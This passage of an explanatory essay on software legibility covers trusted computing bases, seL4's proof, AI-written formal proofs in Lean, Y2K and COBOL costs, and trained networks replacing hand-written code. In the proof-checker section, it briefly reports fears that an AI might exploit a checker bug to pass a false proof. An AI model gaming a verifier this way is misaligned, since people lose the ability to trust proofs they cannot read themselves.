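*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls this principle "economy of mechanism." The parts that protect information should be as small and simple as possible because someone has to inspect them line by line, which is hopeless if the design is large and complicated. Another of the tutorial's principles, least privilege, is to give each program only the access it needs for its job.

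### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a system to be secure. "Trusted" means that people have to rely on it, whether or not it deserves their trust.

Suppose the billing company wants each customer to see only their own invoices. Its website has a million lines of code, and every page can use the password to the whole database. A mistake on any page could reveal anyone's invoices, so all of that code belongs to the trusted computing base. The company could instead give the password only to a gatekeeper program of 10,000 lines. A page would send the gatekeeper evidence that a customer has logged in and get back that customer's invoices. An attacker who took over a page could still misuse the logins of customers using it, but could no longer copy the whole database.

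The trusted computing base includes the database, the operating system and every library the gatekeeper loads, along with the gatekeeper itself. The xz backdoor, for example, reached the remote login program through a compression library. What belongs in the trusted computing base also depends on what the company wants to protect. The gatekeeper keeps invoices private, but a mistake in the late-fee function could still overcharge every customer.

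### Counting defects

A small core is likely to contain fewer defects and takes less time to check. At 0.5 defects per 1,000 lines, the gatekeeper would contain about 5 defects and the website about 500. A careful reviewer who can check 1,000 lines a day would need two weeks for the gatekeeper and more than four years for the website.

These counts are only a rough guide. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) collects estimates of defect rates, and 0.5 per 1,000 lines is the most optimistic of them. Another estimate is an average of 6, which would give the gatekeeper alone 60 defects. The code in a small core may also be unusually difficult. *Software Engineering Stories* (1995) describes John Seymour, an IBM programmer who, in about 1970, ticked every line of a printed program during a final inspection and ticked the critical lines twice. His most critical routines still had 1.1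 to 1.2 defects per 1,000 lines.

Most defects are not security holes, and a programmer can shorten code without making it easier to check. The short late-fee function has half as many lines as the long one but would take a reviewer longer to check.

### Linux's flaws under a smaller kernel

An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the machine. The Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code in 2018, including device drivers, file systems and networking code, and a flaw in any of these can give an attacker control of the whole computer. A microkernel keeps only basic functions, such as separating programs and passing messages between them. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs with limited access.

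Biggs, Lee and Heiser asked how much harm Linux's worst flaws would have done under such a design. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 by late 2017. They then imagined a system that did everything Linux does but ran on a microkernel called seL4. On it ran a faultless application that needed the network, stored files and the screen. Two of the researchers separately judged how each flaw would affect this application, and the third settled any disagreements. They could classify 112 of the flaws:

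| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the flaw is confined to a part the application doesn't need | 33 | 29% |
| None, if someone has proved the microkernel correct | 12 | 11% |
| An attacker can only cut off a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can read or alter some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

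One flaw in the first row was in a driver for wireless devices. On Linux, an attacker could send it a malformed message and perhaps run code with full control of the machine. On a microkernel, the same attack would give the attacker control of only the driver.

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, but that figure includes the 38% that would still expose or corrupt data. The first two rows are more informative because they show that separating the parts would have neutralized 33 flaws, and proving the kernel correct only 12 more. A team that lacks the resources for a proof could therefore still get much of the benefit from separation.

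These are expert judgments about a system that nobody had built, and Heiser is one of seL4's creators. The researchers counted Linux's flaws but not the new ones that rewritten drivers and file systems would contain. They also assumed that applications would be designed to survive a captured service, for example by encrypting their own files, and acknowledge that most existing ones are not. Of the 115 vulnerabilities, 74 have identification numbers from 2016 or 2017, so the results largely reflect what people were finding in those two years.

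### What it took to prove seL4 correct

A small kernel can still have serious flaws. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in systems built on the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. The developers of seL4 therefore wrote a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification describes. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers all of them.

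The kernel has about 9,000 lines. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of code. microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog, puts the original proof at about 12 person-years. The larger figure probably includes more of the work on general tools. By the blog's estimate, building a system this way costs two to three times as much as building a similar one with ordinary testing and review.

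According to the same post, proof effort grows with the square of the code's size, so a core one-tenth the size needs a hundredth of the work. Linux is about 2,900 times as long as seL4, so the rule would put its proof at 100 million person-years. That estimate is too rough to take literally, but the rule explains why Heiser considered a proof of Linux out of the question.

The proof also assumes that the specification describes what people want and that the hardware behaves as modelled. One of the five flaws that seL4 would not have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. An attacker could use the driver's access to a shared connection inside the phone to replace the start-up software and take control before the kernel ran.

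### What a small core costs

Separation makes some operations slower, because a program that needs a file has to exchange messages with another program instead of calling the kernel once. Biggs and colleagues recall that early microkernels were slow enough to make products fail, including an IBM operating system that cost $2 billion. *Why change the kernel ...?* (Heiser, 2025) estimates a much smaller slowdown for seL4. A busy system makes 61,000 requests a second, and each needs about two extra round trips of 1,000 processor cycles. That adds up to 122 million cycles a second, or 4% of the capacity of a 3 GHz processor core. The estimate covers only the switching between programs, and it comes from an advocate of the design.

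The extra programming may be a bigger drawback than the lost speed. Developers have to rewrite drivers and file systems as separate programs, and an application that can't trust the file system has to do its own encryption. At the billing company, both the pages and the gatekeeper would have to check who is logged in. Even so, if the gatekeeper took 60 days to build and 10 to review, the total would be far less than the 1,000 days needed to review the whole website.

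Keeping the core small also moves complexity into the programs around it. seL4's family of microkernels grew from 6,000 to only 9,000 lines in 20 years, partly because new features went into those programs instead. The programs still have bugs that somebody has to fix. They also have more connections with each other, and unexpected interactions between components caused all three outages in the STELLA report. Failures may therefore be harder to diagnose in a system designed this way, even though the system is easier to secure.

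### Proofs that nobody has to read

The case for a small core assumes that checking takes a lot of work, but AI has made one kind of checking, formal verification, much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

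The libraries already had small test programs for fuzzing. Claude turned each test into a statement to prove, namely that the program ends normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 of these programs, compiled for a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover anything else the libraries can do, or the same code compiled for a different processor.

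The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, the proofs would have taken 18,000 person-years, though machine-written proofs are probably much wordier than those written by people.

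Nobody has to read these proofs, because a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that proof writing is an ideal job for AI because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handcrafted code without one.

The clearest demonstration comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It had 17 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after people had confirmed four things:

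1. The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same result.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people, accept the proof.

KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) observed on November 22 that nobody had yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People could be sure the hypothesis was true without knowing why.

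The proof checker is itself a trusted computing base, and its designers follow economy of mechanism. Lean accepts a proof only if a small core program, its kernel, has checked it. Despite the kernel's small size, AI models found a spate of bugs in it and in other checkers during 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and it was used to check the Riemann proof.

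### What people still have to understand

A company that wanted a proof of its billing program would need the same kinds of human checks, but most of them would be harder:

| What people must check | Riemann hypothesis | Billing program |
|---|---|---|
| The statement proved | Experts had vetted it in advance | The company has to write its own rules precisely |
| The assumptions | Three standard axioms | The processor, operating system, database and stored records behave as modelled |
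| The checker | Several independent programs | The same |

In the botched grace-period change to the short late-fee function, a programmer replaces only the first 30 with 45. On day 61, a customer with a $1,000 invoice then owes $30 instead of $15. The function doesn't crash, and the fee stays below a tenth of the invoice, so proofs of both properties would succeed. To catch the mistake, someone has to state how the fee should grow with time. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

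*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications and models. Its authors' employer sells verification services, but Google's work on the messaging app Signal also suggests this. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of Signal's code. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust. At 1,000 lines a day, a reviewer could check those lines in 26 days, but would need about 18 years to read the proof. Still, 26,000 lines is almost three times the length of seL4, so the part that people must trust is not always small.

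Proving properties of the compiled program can shrink the part of a system that must be trusted. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that this removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles (2026) replies in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the models of the processor and of Linux remain and need their own checking. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties proved each time.

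Proofs can also let a team keep readable code without giving up speed. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that an AI agent from the company Harmonic proved a faster version of a C arithmetic library equivalent to the original. A team could do the same with its own code, keeping a slow, readable version as the specification and running a fast, unreadable version proved equivalent to it. The readable version would have to be correct, because the fast one would have the same mistakes.

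Proofs need maintenance too. *libshrincs* (2026), which presents a cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof, warns that a change to the specification may require updating both of the library's proofs. It also says that no such library should depend on one company's AI model for this work.

For a team that can afford such proofs, clarity matters less in code where a proof covers everything the team cares about, and more in the specification, the model of the surrounding system, and any unproven code. The billing company would benefit most from a readable statement of its fee rules and of who may see which invoice. If its programmers still edit the rest by hand, they will also need to understand that code, because a proof that it works doesn't show how to change it.

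## The cost of lost understanding: Y2K and COBOL systems

Programmers take their understanding of a program with them when they leave, and their documentation gradually goes out of date. Eventually some of the organization's rules exist only in the program. A billing company's software may keep exempting charities from late fees after everyone has forgotten whether the law requires the exemption or a manager granted it as a favor.

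This loss costs an organization little until it has to change the program. The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, forced almost every organization with old software to check it at the same time, so it gives some idea of what recovering lost understanding can cost.

### Why two-digit years made sense

Early programmers stored the year 1965 as "65". In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999), the US Senate's special committee on Y2K describes this as a short-term answer to the very high cost of computer memory in the 1950s and 1960s. Programmers expected companies to replace the programs long before 2000.

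The lifetime calculation supports their choice. With a 10% discount rate and a 10% yearly chance of scrapping the program, a day of work saved 35 years ahead is worth about a thousandth of a day now. Avoiding a 1,000-day repair in 2000 would therefore have justified less than one day of extra work in 1965, but 134 days in 1990.

But by then two-digit years had become the standard way to exchange data. New software that used four digits internally would have had to convert every date it exchanged with older programs, and the Senate committee notes that this conversion made software more complex and expensive. Programmers therefore kept using two digits after the original reason for doing so had gone.

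Suppose the billing company sent an invoice on December 15, 1999, and checked it on January 20, 2000. The invoice was 36 days old, so the customer owed a late fee. A program that read "00" as 1900 would calculate an age of about minus 36,500 days and charge no late fee, without giving an error message.

### Finding, fixing and testing

Programmers could repair a date by storing all four digits of the year, or by keeping two digits and adding a rule, for example that 00 to 49 meant the 2000s and 50 to 99 the 1900s. Either repair was usually simple. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department report, attributed most of the cost to finding the errors and testing the repairs. Some experts thought testing alone accounted for up to half the cost, because a repair could easily break something else. Others found that 5 to 10% of software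 still had defects after repair and extensive checking.

Finding the dates was slow partly because the code was hard to read. Searching for "days" finds the calculation in the longer of the two late-fee functions, but not in the short one, where the variable for the number of days is named `b`. The railroad Union Pacific expected to spend 200,000 hours converting 7,000 programs with 12 million lines of code. That is a year of work for 100 people, at 60 lines an hour each.

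The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that many organizations found their software inventories were wrong or missing, and that many documented their old systems for the first time. Cost estimates rose as companies looked more closely. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, according to the committee's 1999 report.

### What the repair cost

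The best-known forecast came from the research firm Gartner. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) explains that Gartner multiplied 575 billion lines of code by $1.10 a line to reach roughly $600 billion worldwide. Charles Billingsley, an analyst at the firm Input, objected that about 80% of date routines needed no repair because programs didn't use them in calculations. That would cut the bill to $120 billion. Gartner's Bruce Hall replied that companies would have to spend a lot of money just to find out which routines those were.

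Hall's reply explains why illegible software was expensive. A company that didn't know which dates mattered had to examine all of them instead of repairing only the ones that did.

Later estimates were lower. The Senate committee collected most of those in this table, and the federal forecast of $30 billion comes from Government Executive's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1996):

| Estimate by | World | United States | US federal government |
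|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 1996 | $600 billion | | up to $30 billion |
| Gartner, cited in 2000 | | $150–225 billion | |
| IDC, another research firm | $320 billion | $134 billion | |
| Commerce Department, 1999 | | about $100 billion | |
| Office of Management and Budget | | | $8.3 billion |

All of these figures cover more than the cost of lost understanding. They include new equipment, some of which companies would have bought a few years later anyway. Even a perfectly clear program with two-digit years would have needed repair and testing.

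### Was the money wasted?

January 1, 2000 brought only minor failures, and some people concluded that the danger had never been serious. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. The many small businesses and schools that had done little had no serious trouble either. Quiggin concludes that most organizations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that could never be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest when errors appeared, a strategy known as "fix on failure".

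Quiggin also explains why so few managers chose to wait. Spending too much was unlikely to get a manager sued, whereas a manager who skipped the repairs would get little credit for saving money and could be blamed, and in the United States sued, if anything failed.

Defenders of the spending had several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that date failures had occurred in many business systems but stayed small because of the repairs. It added that developing countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns. The Senate committee pointed out that countries that started late could use American tools and experience, that multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites, and that some organizations had set their clocks back.

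Quiggin answers that Italy was full of computers, and that if countries could save money by starting late and copying others, Australia should have done the same. This answer is good for small firms and ordinary office systems, but weaker for the large old systems that run banks and governments, because Italy repaired its critical systems too. The case that Y2K spending was excessive is also strong for the chips inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3% of them to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

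Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that IDC estimated the world had overspent on Y2K by $70 billion. That is about a fifth of IDC's estimate of total Y2K spending. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected even the $70 billion figure, saying it relied on comparisons with countries such as Russia and Vietnam.

Fixing software only after it fails is cheaper when people understand the code. A company with a clear billing program could risk a wrong fee in January because a programmer would find the cause within hours, while a company whose last expert had retired might need weeks. Some of the Y2K spending that looks wasteful was probably insurance that companies would not have needed if they had understood their systems better.

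### COBOL in banks and governments

Many of the systems that needed checking were written in COBOL, a programming language for business dating from 1959. OpenAI puts the share of the world's banks that still rely on it at nearly 40%, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). COBOL is not hard to read line by line, because its designers made it resemble English:

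```cobol
IF DAYS-SINCE-INVOICE > 30 AND CUSTOMER-TYPE NOT = 2
    COMPUTE LATE-FEE = INVOICE-TOTAL * 0.015
END-IF
```

Someone who has never seen COBOL can follow this, though, as in the short late-fee function, nothing explains customer type 2. Programs become harder to understand as they grow and age. Wisconsin's unemployment benefits system had about 8.6 million lines in 2020, after 50 years of additions. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, says such programs survive partly because of the business rules and data connections that have built up around them. Anyone replacing the language would still have to deal with both.

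In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) named the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of replacement. Eight use outdated languages and seven have known security weaknesses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. The Treasury systems on the list run on COBOL and assembler. GAO had listed ten such systems in 2019, and by early 2025 agencies had finished replacing only three. The other seven were 23 to 59 years old and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run, according to FedScoop.

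Those running costs include hardware and staff that a new system would need too. GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023) warns that relying on languages such as COBOL raises costs and that fewer people have the necessary skills. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make agencies list every legacy system they use, according to CGI (2026), a technology contractor. Many organizations had to make such lists for Y2K.

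### Unemployment claims in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, and Congress changed the rules for unemployment benefits within weeks. State computer systems had to handle the new rules while processing record numbers of claims. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares the 28 states whose benefit systems still used COBOL with the 22 that had replaced it.

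The study measures how far spending on credit and debit cards fell in each group after the national emergency began on March 13. It fell 4.1 percentage points further in the COBOL states. But those states leaned Democratic, and people there stayed home more, which would have reduced spending whatever software the state used. After allowing for how each state voted in 2016, Navarrete finds a gap of 2.8 points. With further adjustments, the gap is between 2.4 and 2.8 points. He estimates that it lowered economic output by at least $40 billion between April and July.

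The proposed cause is late payment. In the second half of 2020, both groups paid many claims more than 70 days late, but the share of such claims rose by about 2 percentage points more in the COBOL states. Wisconsin was still processing March claims in June. Its staff for handling rejected claims grew from 16 to 140, partly because the new federal programs made the claims more complicated.

The estimated loss looks too large for the measured delays. Navarrete cites research by Ganong and colleagues, who found that the extra $600 a week that Congress added to benefits raised total spending by 2.7%. The spending gap between COBOL states and other states is about the same size, although only a few more claims in every hundred were very late. Navarrete suggests that some people gave up applying, that the data don't capture delays in filing, and that lower spending by claimants reduced other people's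 incomes. These effects may be real, but he has only suggestive evidence that people gave up. The gap also persisted until December, months after the $600 payments ended. Some of it probably reflects differences between the states that the adjustments didn't account for.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of COBOL. Navarrete uses the language as a sign of an outdated system, and acknowledges that these systems often had other faults, such as websites that didn't work on phones. He suggests that states could start with cheaper repairs, like making passwords easier to reset. A state that had left its website alone for 15 years had probably neglected its staffing and procedures too. The results are therefore better evidence about general neglect than about hard-to-read code.

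Two details do suggest that the code was a problem. Several states couldn't find enough COBOL programmers, and some programmers came out of retirement to help. The difficulty of changing state systems also influenced the law, in states with and without COBOL. Many policymakers would have preferred to replace a larger share of each person's wages, but changing the systems to do that would have delayed payments too long, so Congress chose a flat $600. As a result, the typical claimant received more from benefits than from their old job.

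### Keep the old system or replace it?

Before the pandemic, a smaller share of payments were very late in the COBOL states than in other states. Their systems worked well as long as the rules and the number of claims stayed roughly the same, a record that any replacement would lack at first.

Replacing the systems appears cheap compared with a $40 billion loss. Based on a Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million, Navarrete calculates that all 28 states could have modernized for less than $500 million. This assumes that the projects succeed and stay within budget, and Navarrete cites research showing that modernization alone doesn't necessarily solve the problems. MeriTalk quotes GAO's warning that a failed project wastes money and keeps an "increasingly vulnerable and obsolete" system in use for longer.

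The risk that a replacement project will fail can reverse the decision to replace a system. Suppose a replacement costs $50 million and would save $8 million a year. Suppose also that the system has a 2% chance each year of becoming unnecessary. At a 10% discount rate, the savings are worth $65 million, so replacement pays. If the project has a 30% chance of failing and saving nothing, the expected savings fall to $46 million, which is less than the cost. Replacing the system one part at a time limits the loss from any single failure, but the old and new parts then have to work together. GAO reported in 2013 that some states had found it difficult to make them do so.

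### How much AI can recover

AI can now explain old code quickly, and understanding the code was the most expensive part of the Y2K repair apart from testing. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes work at APIS IT, which runs computer systems for the Croatian government. Some of its programs dated from the early 1990s, used PL/I (another old mainframe language) and had almost no documentation. IBM reports that its AI tool made documenting them ten times faster, and that the operators confirmed all of the documentation was accurate.

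Translation has improved too. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's COBOL migration tests. Smith points out that translating the code is only part of the job, because the new program must also preserve the business rules, arithmetic precision and the system's behavior in live use.

Translating a program into another language can introduce errors, for example in arithmetic. A 1.5% fee on a $67 invoice is exactly $1.005. A COBOL program that rounds half-cents up charges $1.01. A careless translation into Python charges $1.00, because Python's ordinary numbers are binary and store 1.005 as slightly less. A test that compares the two programs on enough invoices will find the difference, but someone still has to decide which amount the contract requires.

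OpenAI and IBM both sell the tools they describe, and documenting a system faster does not produce a working replacement for it. A bank or government agency's record of a whole migration, including the cost of testing and the errors customers encountered afterwards, would be better evidence. 24matins concludes that experts still need to supervise the work.

AI could make code that nobody understands much faster to repair, but a rough calculation suggests that testing would limit the savings. Suppose a repair like Y2K takes 1,000 days: 400 to find the dates, 100 to fix them and 500 to test the result. If AI cuts finding and fixing to a tenth but people test as before, the repair still takes 550 days. If AI also halves the testing, it takes 300. Faster testing may therefore matter more than a model that reads code faster.

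The Croatian result also depended on operators who knew the system well enough to check what the AI wrote. If they had retired, the AI could have produced the same documents just as fast, but nobody could have confirmed them from experience. An organization with an old system should therefore have AI document it while the people who remember how it works and why are still there to correct mistakes.

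## Replacing hand-written code with trained networks

Some engineers prefer training a neural network to writing a program's rules. The network's behavior depends on weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network's answers fit a collection of examples. People can't read the weights as rules. Supporters argue that a network can still be cheaper to maintain than readable code, because people improve it by changing the examples and retraining it. If supporters are right, the legibility tax could stay positive however long a system lasts.

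### The case for Software 2.0

*Software 2.0* (2017), by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, is the best-known argument for replacing hand-written code with trained networks. In ordinary software, programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a program that a machine can run. In Software 2.0, the source code is a set of examples plus a rough outline of the network, and training turns these into the finished network. When the network gets a rare case wrong, the team adds correctly labeled examples of that case. Most of the staff collect and clean data, while a few programmers maintain the conventional code used for training. Some changes become easier. For example, a team can double a network's speed by removing half of its channels (parallel parts of the network) and retraining it, though its answers will be slightly worse.

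Warden (2017), in *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, applies the argument to maintenance. Drawing on projects at Google's parent company, he compares replacing a tangle of modules with one network to combining several debts into a single loan with lower payments. He thinks little is lost, because many large systems are already too complex for any one person to understand. That is a fair point about a system that is already tangled, but a team that could have a clear program loses more by using a network.

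Clark (2017), in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*, reports that Google Translate went from about 500,000 lines of code to 500. The figures come from someone who attended a talk by Google's Jeff Dean, and Clark warns that the 500 lines probably rely on a vast amount of supporting code. Published line counts for other translation software suggest a smaller reduction. *OpenNMT* (2018) describes a neural translation toolkit whose three versions range from under 4,000 lines to about 16,000, while Moses, an older statistical system, has more than 100,000. That is a reduction of roughly 6 to 25 times, compared with 1,000 times in the Google figures. The toolkit's developers say newcomers can easily understand all of it, but this applies to the code and not to what a trained network has learned.

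Google had a good reason to replace its old translation system with a neural network, regardless of the effect on maintenance costs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the network made 60% fewer errors than the old system when translating between English and French, Spanish or Chinese.

Tesla made a similar change to Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. According to its release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), a single network replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". The change covered only city streets, and highway driving moved to a network at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Like the Translate figures, the line count measures how much code Tesla removed but not how much work the network needs.

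### Entanglement

Two years before Karpathy's essay, Sculley, Holt and colleagues reported in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that Google engineers had found systems that rely on trained models quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain, largely because of connections that don't appear in the code.

They call one of these problems entanglement, and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even a model with two weights shows how it works. Suppose the billing company trains a model to predict how late each customer will pay, using how late they paid last year and how much they owe now. All three quantities are standardized, which means rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trained model is

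predicted lateness = 0.5 × past lateness + 0.4 × current debt

Customers who paid late in the past tend to owe more now, and the correlation between the two inputs is 0.8. A customer who is one unit above average in past lateness is therefore, on average, 0.8 units above average in debt. If the company removes debt from the model and retrains it, past lateness takes over the part of the prediction that it shares with debt. Its new weight is

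0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82

The weight on past lateness has risen by 64%, although customers behave exactly as before. The weight's meaning depends on which other inputs the model has. By contrast, deleting the charity exemption from the late-fee function would not change what the 1.5% rate means.

The effect on accuracy depends on whether anyone retrains the model:

| | Weight on past lateness | Variation in lateness explained |
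|---|---|---|
| Both inputs available | 0.5 | 73% |
| Debt removed and model retrained | 0.82 | 67% |
| Debt replaced by its average, model not retrained | 0.5 | 57% |

The case in the last row could occur if another department stopped recording debts and the database filled in the average for everyone. The program would then make worse predictions without showing an error message.

The retrained model can also go wrong if customers change. If the correlation between past lateness and debt falls to 0.3, the best weight becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. A model that still uses 0.82 will give past lateness too much weight. An engineer can do this calculation for two weights, but not for millions.

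### Other hidden debts

The missing debt figures are an example of a data dependency, in which a model relies on data that someone else controls. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbers and gives its model both the old and the new ones. The model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions for those products get worse. Programmers have good tools for finding every place that calls a function, but far fewer for finding every model that uses a column of data.

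An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. Suppose a billing team has a model that predicts late payments, and the sales department finds the predictions in a log file and starts using them to set credit limits. When the billing team next retrains the model, some customers' credit limits change, and nobody on the team knows why.

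Feedback loops arise when a model affects the data it later learns from. If the billing company phones the customers it expects to pay late, many will pay on time, and the retrained model will classify them as reliable. This loop is fairly easy to spot, but in a hidden feedback loop, two separate systems affect each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page where one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving the first changes what visitors click on, which changes the behavior of the second.

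Glue code connects a general-purpose machine-learning package to the rest of a system. If the billing company writes thousands of lines of code to convert its records into one package's format, it will have to rewrite that code to try a different package. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, so a system can be large even if its model is tiny.

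Hand-written software has some of these problems too. Hyrum's Law, for instance, describes undeclared consumers of any widely used interface. But editing one hand-written rule usually changes a few outputs, while retraining a network can change all of them slightly. Warden knew of an earlier version of this criticism and answered that teams were increasingly replacing the whole stack of software with one network. That would remove much of the glue code and the connections between models, but not the dependence on outside data, the undeclared consumers or the feedback loops.

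### Repairing the same fault twice

Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs under both kinds of software. In October 2020 Tesla added a function that let cars pass through some intersections at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the seven conditions the function required, such as no relevant pedestrians nearby and a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less on every road. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided the day after the second meeting to switch the function off, and planned to start updating the cars in early February. The report covers 53,822 vehicles. The repair was unusually easy because Tesla had written the function on purpose and nobody had to search for it.

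In August 2023 Elon Musk demonstrated the network version on a live stream. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the car slowed at a stop sign and drove over the line without halting. It had learned to do this from videos of human drivers, not from a written rule, and Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of drivers stop completely. Musk said Tesla had trained the network specially to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

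At that rate, Tesla would need recordings of about 200,000 approaches to stop signs to find 1,000 full stops. To give full stops the same influence on training as rolling ones, it would have to count each full stop 199 times or discard almost all the other recordings. The discarded recordings might have included other useful examples, such as drivers waiting for a cyclist.

| Step | Hand-written rules | Trained network |
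|---|---|---|
| Locate the fault | Find the responsible rule, which may take long in tangled code | Find which situations go wrong and what the examples teach about them |
| Fix it | Change the rule | Add, remove or relabel examples and retrain |
| Show that nothing else broke | Review the edit and test whatever it could affect | Test the full range of behavior again |

The two kinds of system differ most in the last step. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for European approval, describes the company's network as incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and offers statistics as evidence of safety, including more than 230,000 tests in six European cities without a safety-critical event. Even if the tests were independent and typical of ordinary driving, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as one event in 77,000 tests. Tesla also reports fewer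 collisions than in manual driving, but acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day. A driver also supervises the system and presumably prevents some crashes.

Readable rules don't guarantee safe updates either. Tesla withdrew version 10.3, which still had hand-written driving rules, after problems that included worse left turns and false collision warnings, according to Engadget's *Tesla recalls Full Self Driving feature*. Electrek reported hearing that version 12 was smoother in some situations and worse in others in Tesla's internal testing. An engineer who finds a regression in hand-written code can at least compare the two versions line by line, which reveals little when the versions are sets of weights.

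### When retraining is cheaper

Retraining and testing a network takes about the same amount of work however many faults a team corrects at once. As an invented example, suppose that repairing a fault in a hand-written translation program takes three days. With a network, collecting examples takes one day per fault, and each round of retraining and testing takes 40 days. Correcting 10 faults then takes 30 days by hand and 50 with the network, while correcting 100 takes 300 days by hand and 140 with the network. The network takes less work if the team corrects more than 20 faults at a time. This favors networks for tasks such as translation, which have many small exceptions, few of which need urgent correction.

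Late fees are the opposite case. Changing the grace period takes one edit in the longer late-fee function. A network trained on past invoices would have learned the old rule, and many of those invoices would now be incorrect training examples. To correct them, someone would have to state the new rule exactly, and the company could then run that rule as code.

There is little field evidence on total cost. Sculley and colleagues and Warden reached nearly opposite conclusions from experience within the same group of companies, and neither gives figures or compares the lifetime cost of a trained system with that of a hand-written one. A fair comparison would include data collection, computing, testing and glue code, and would require both systems to do the job equally well. In translation, the two kinds of system did not perform equally well, so even complete cost figures would compare different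 products.

Systems built on language models may reduce some of this work, because the company doesn't have to train a model. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, explains that Karpathy now speaks of "Software 3.0", in which the source code is a prompt written in English. The prompt is readable, but stating the fee rules in it doesn't guarantee that the model will apply them correctly every time. The model is also a data dependency, so the same prompt may produce different answers if the provider replaces the model. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed version of unstable inputs, but this works only while that version remains available, and the company misses later improvements.

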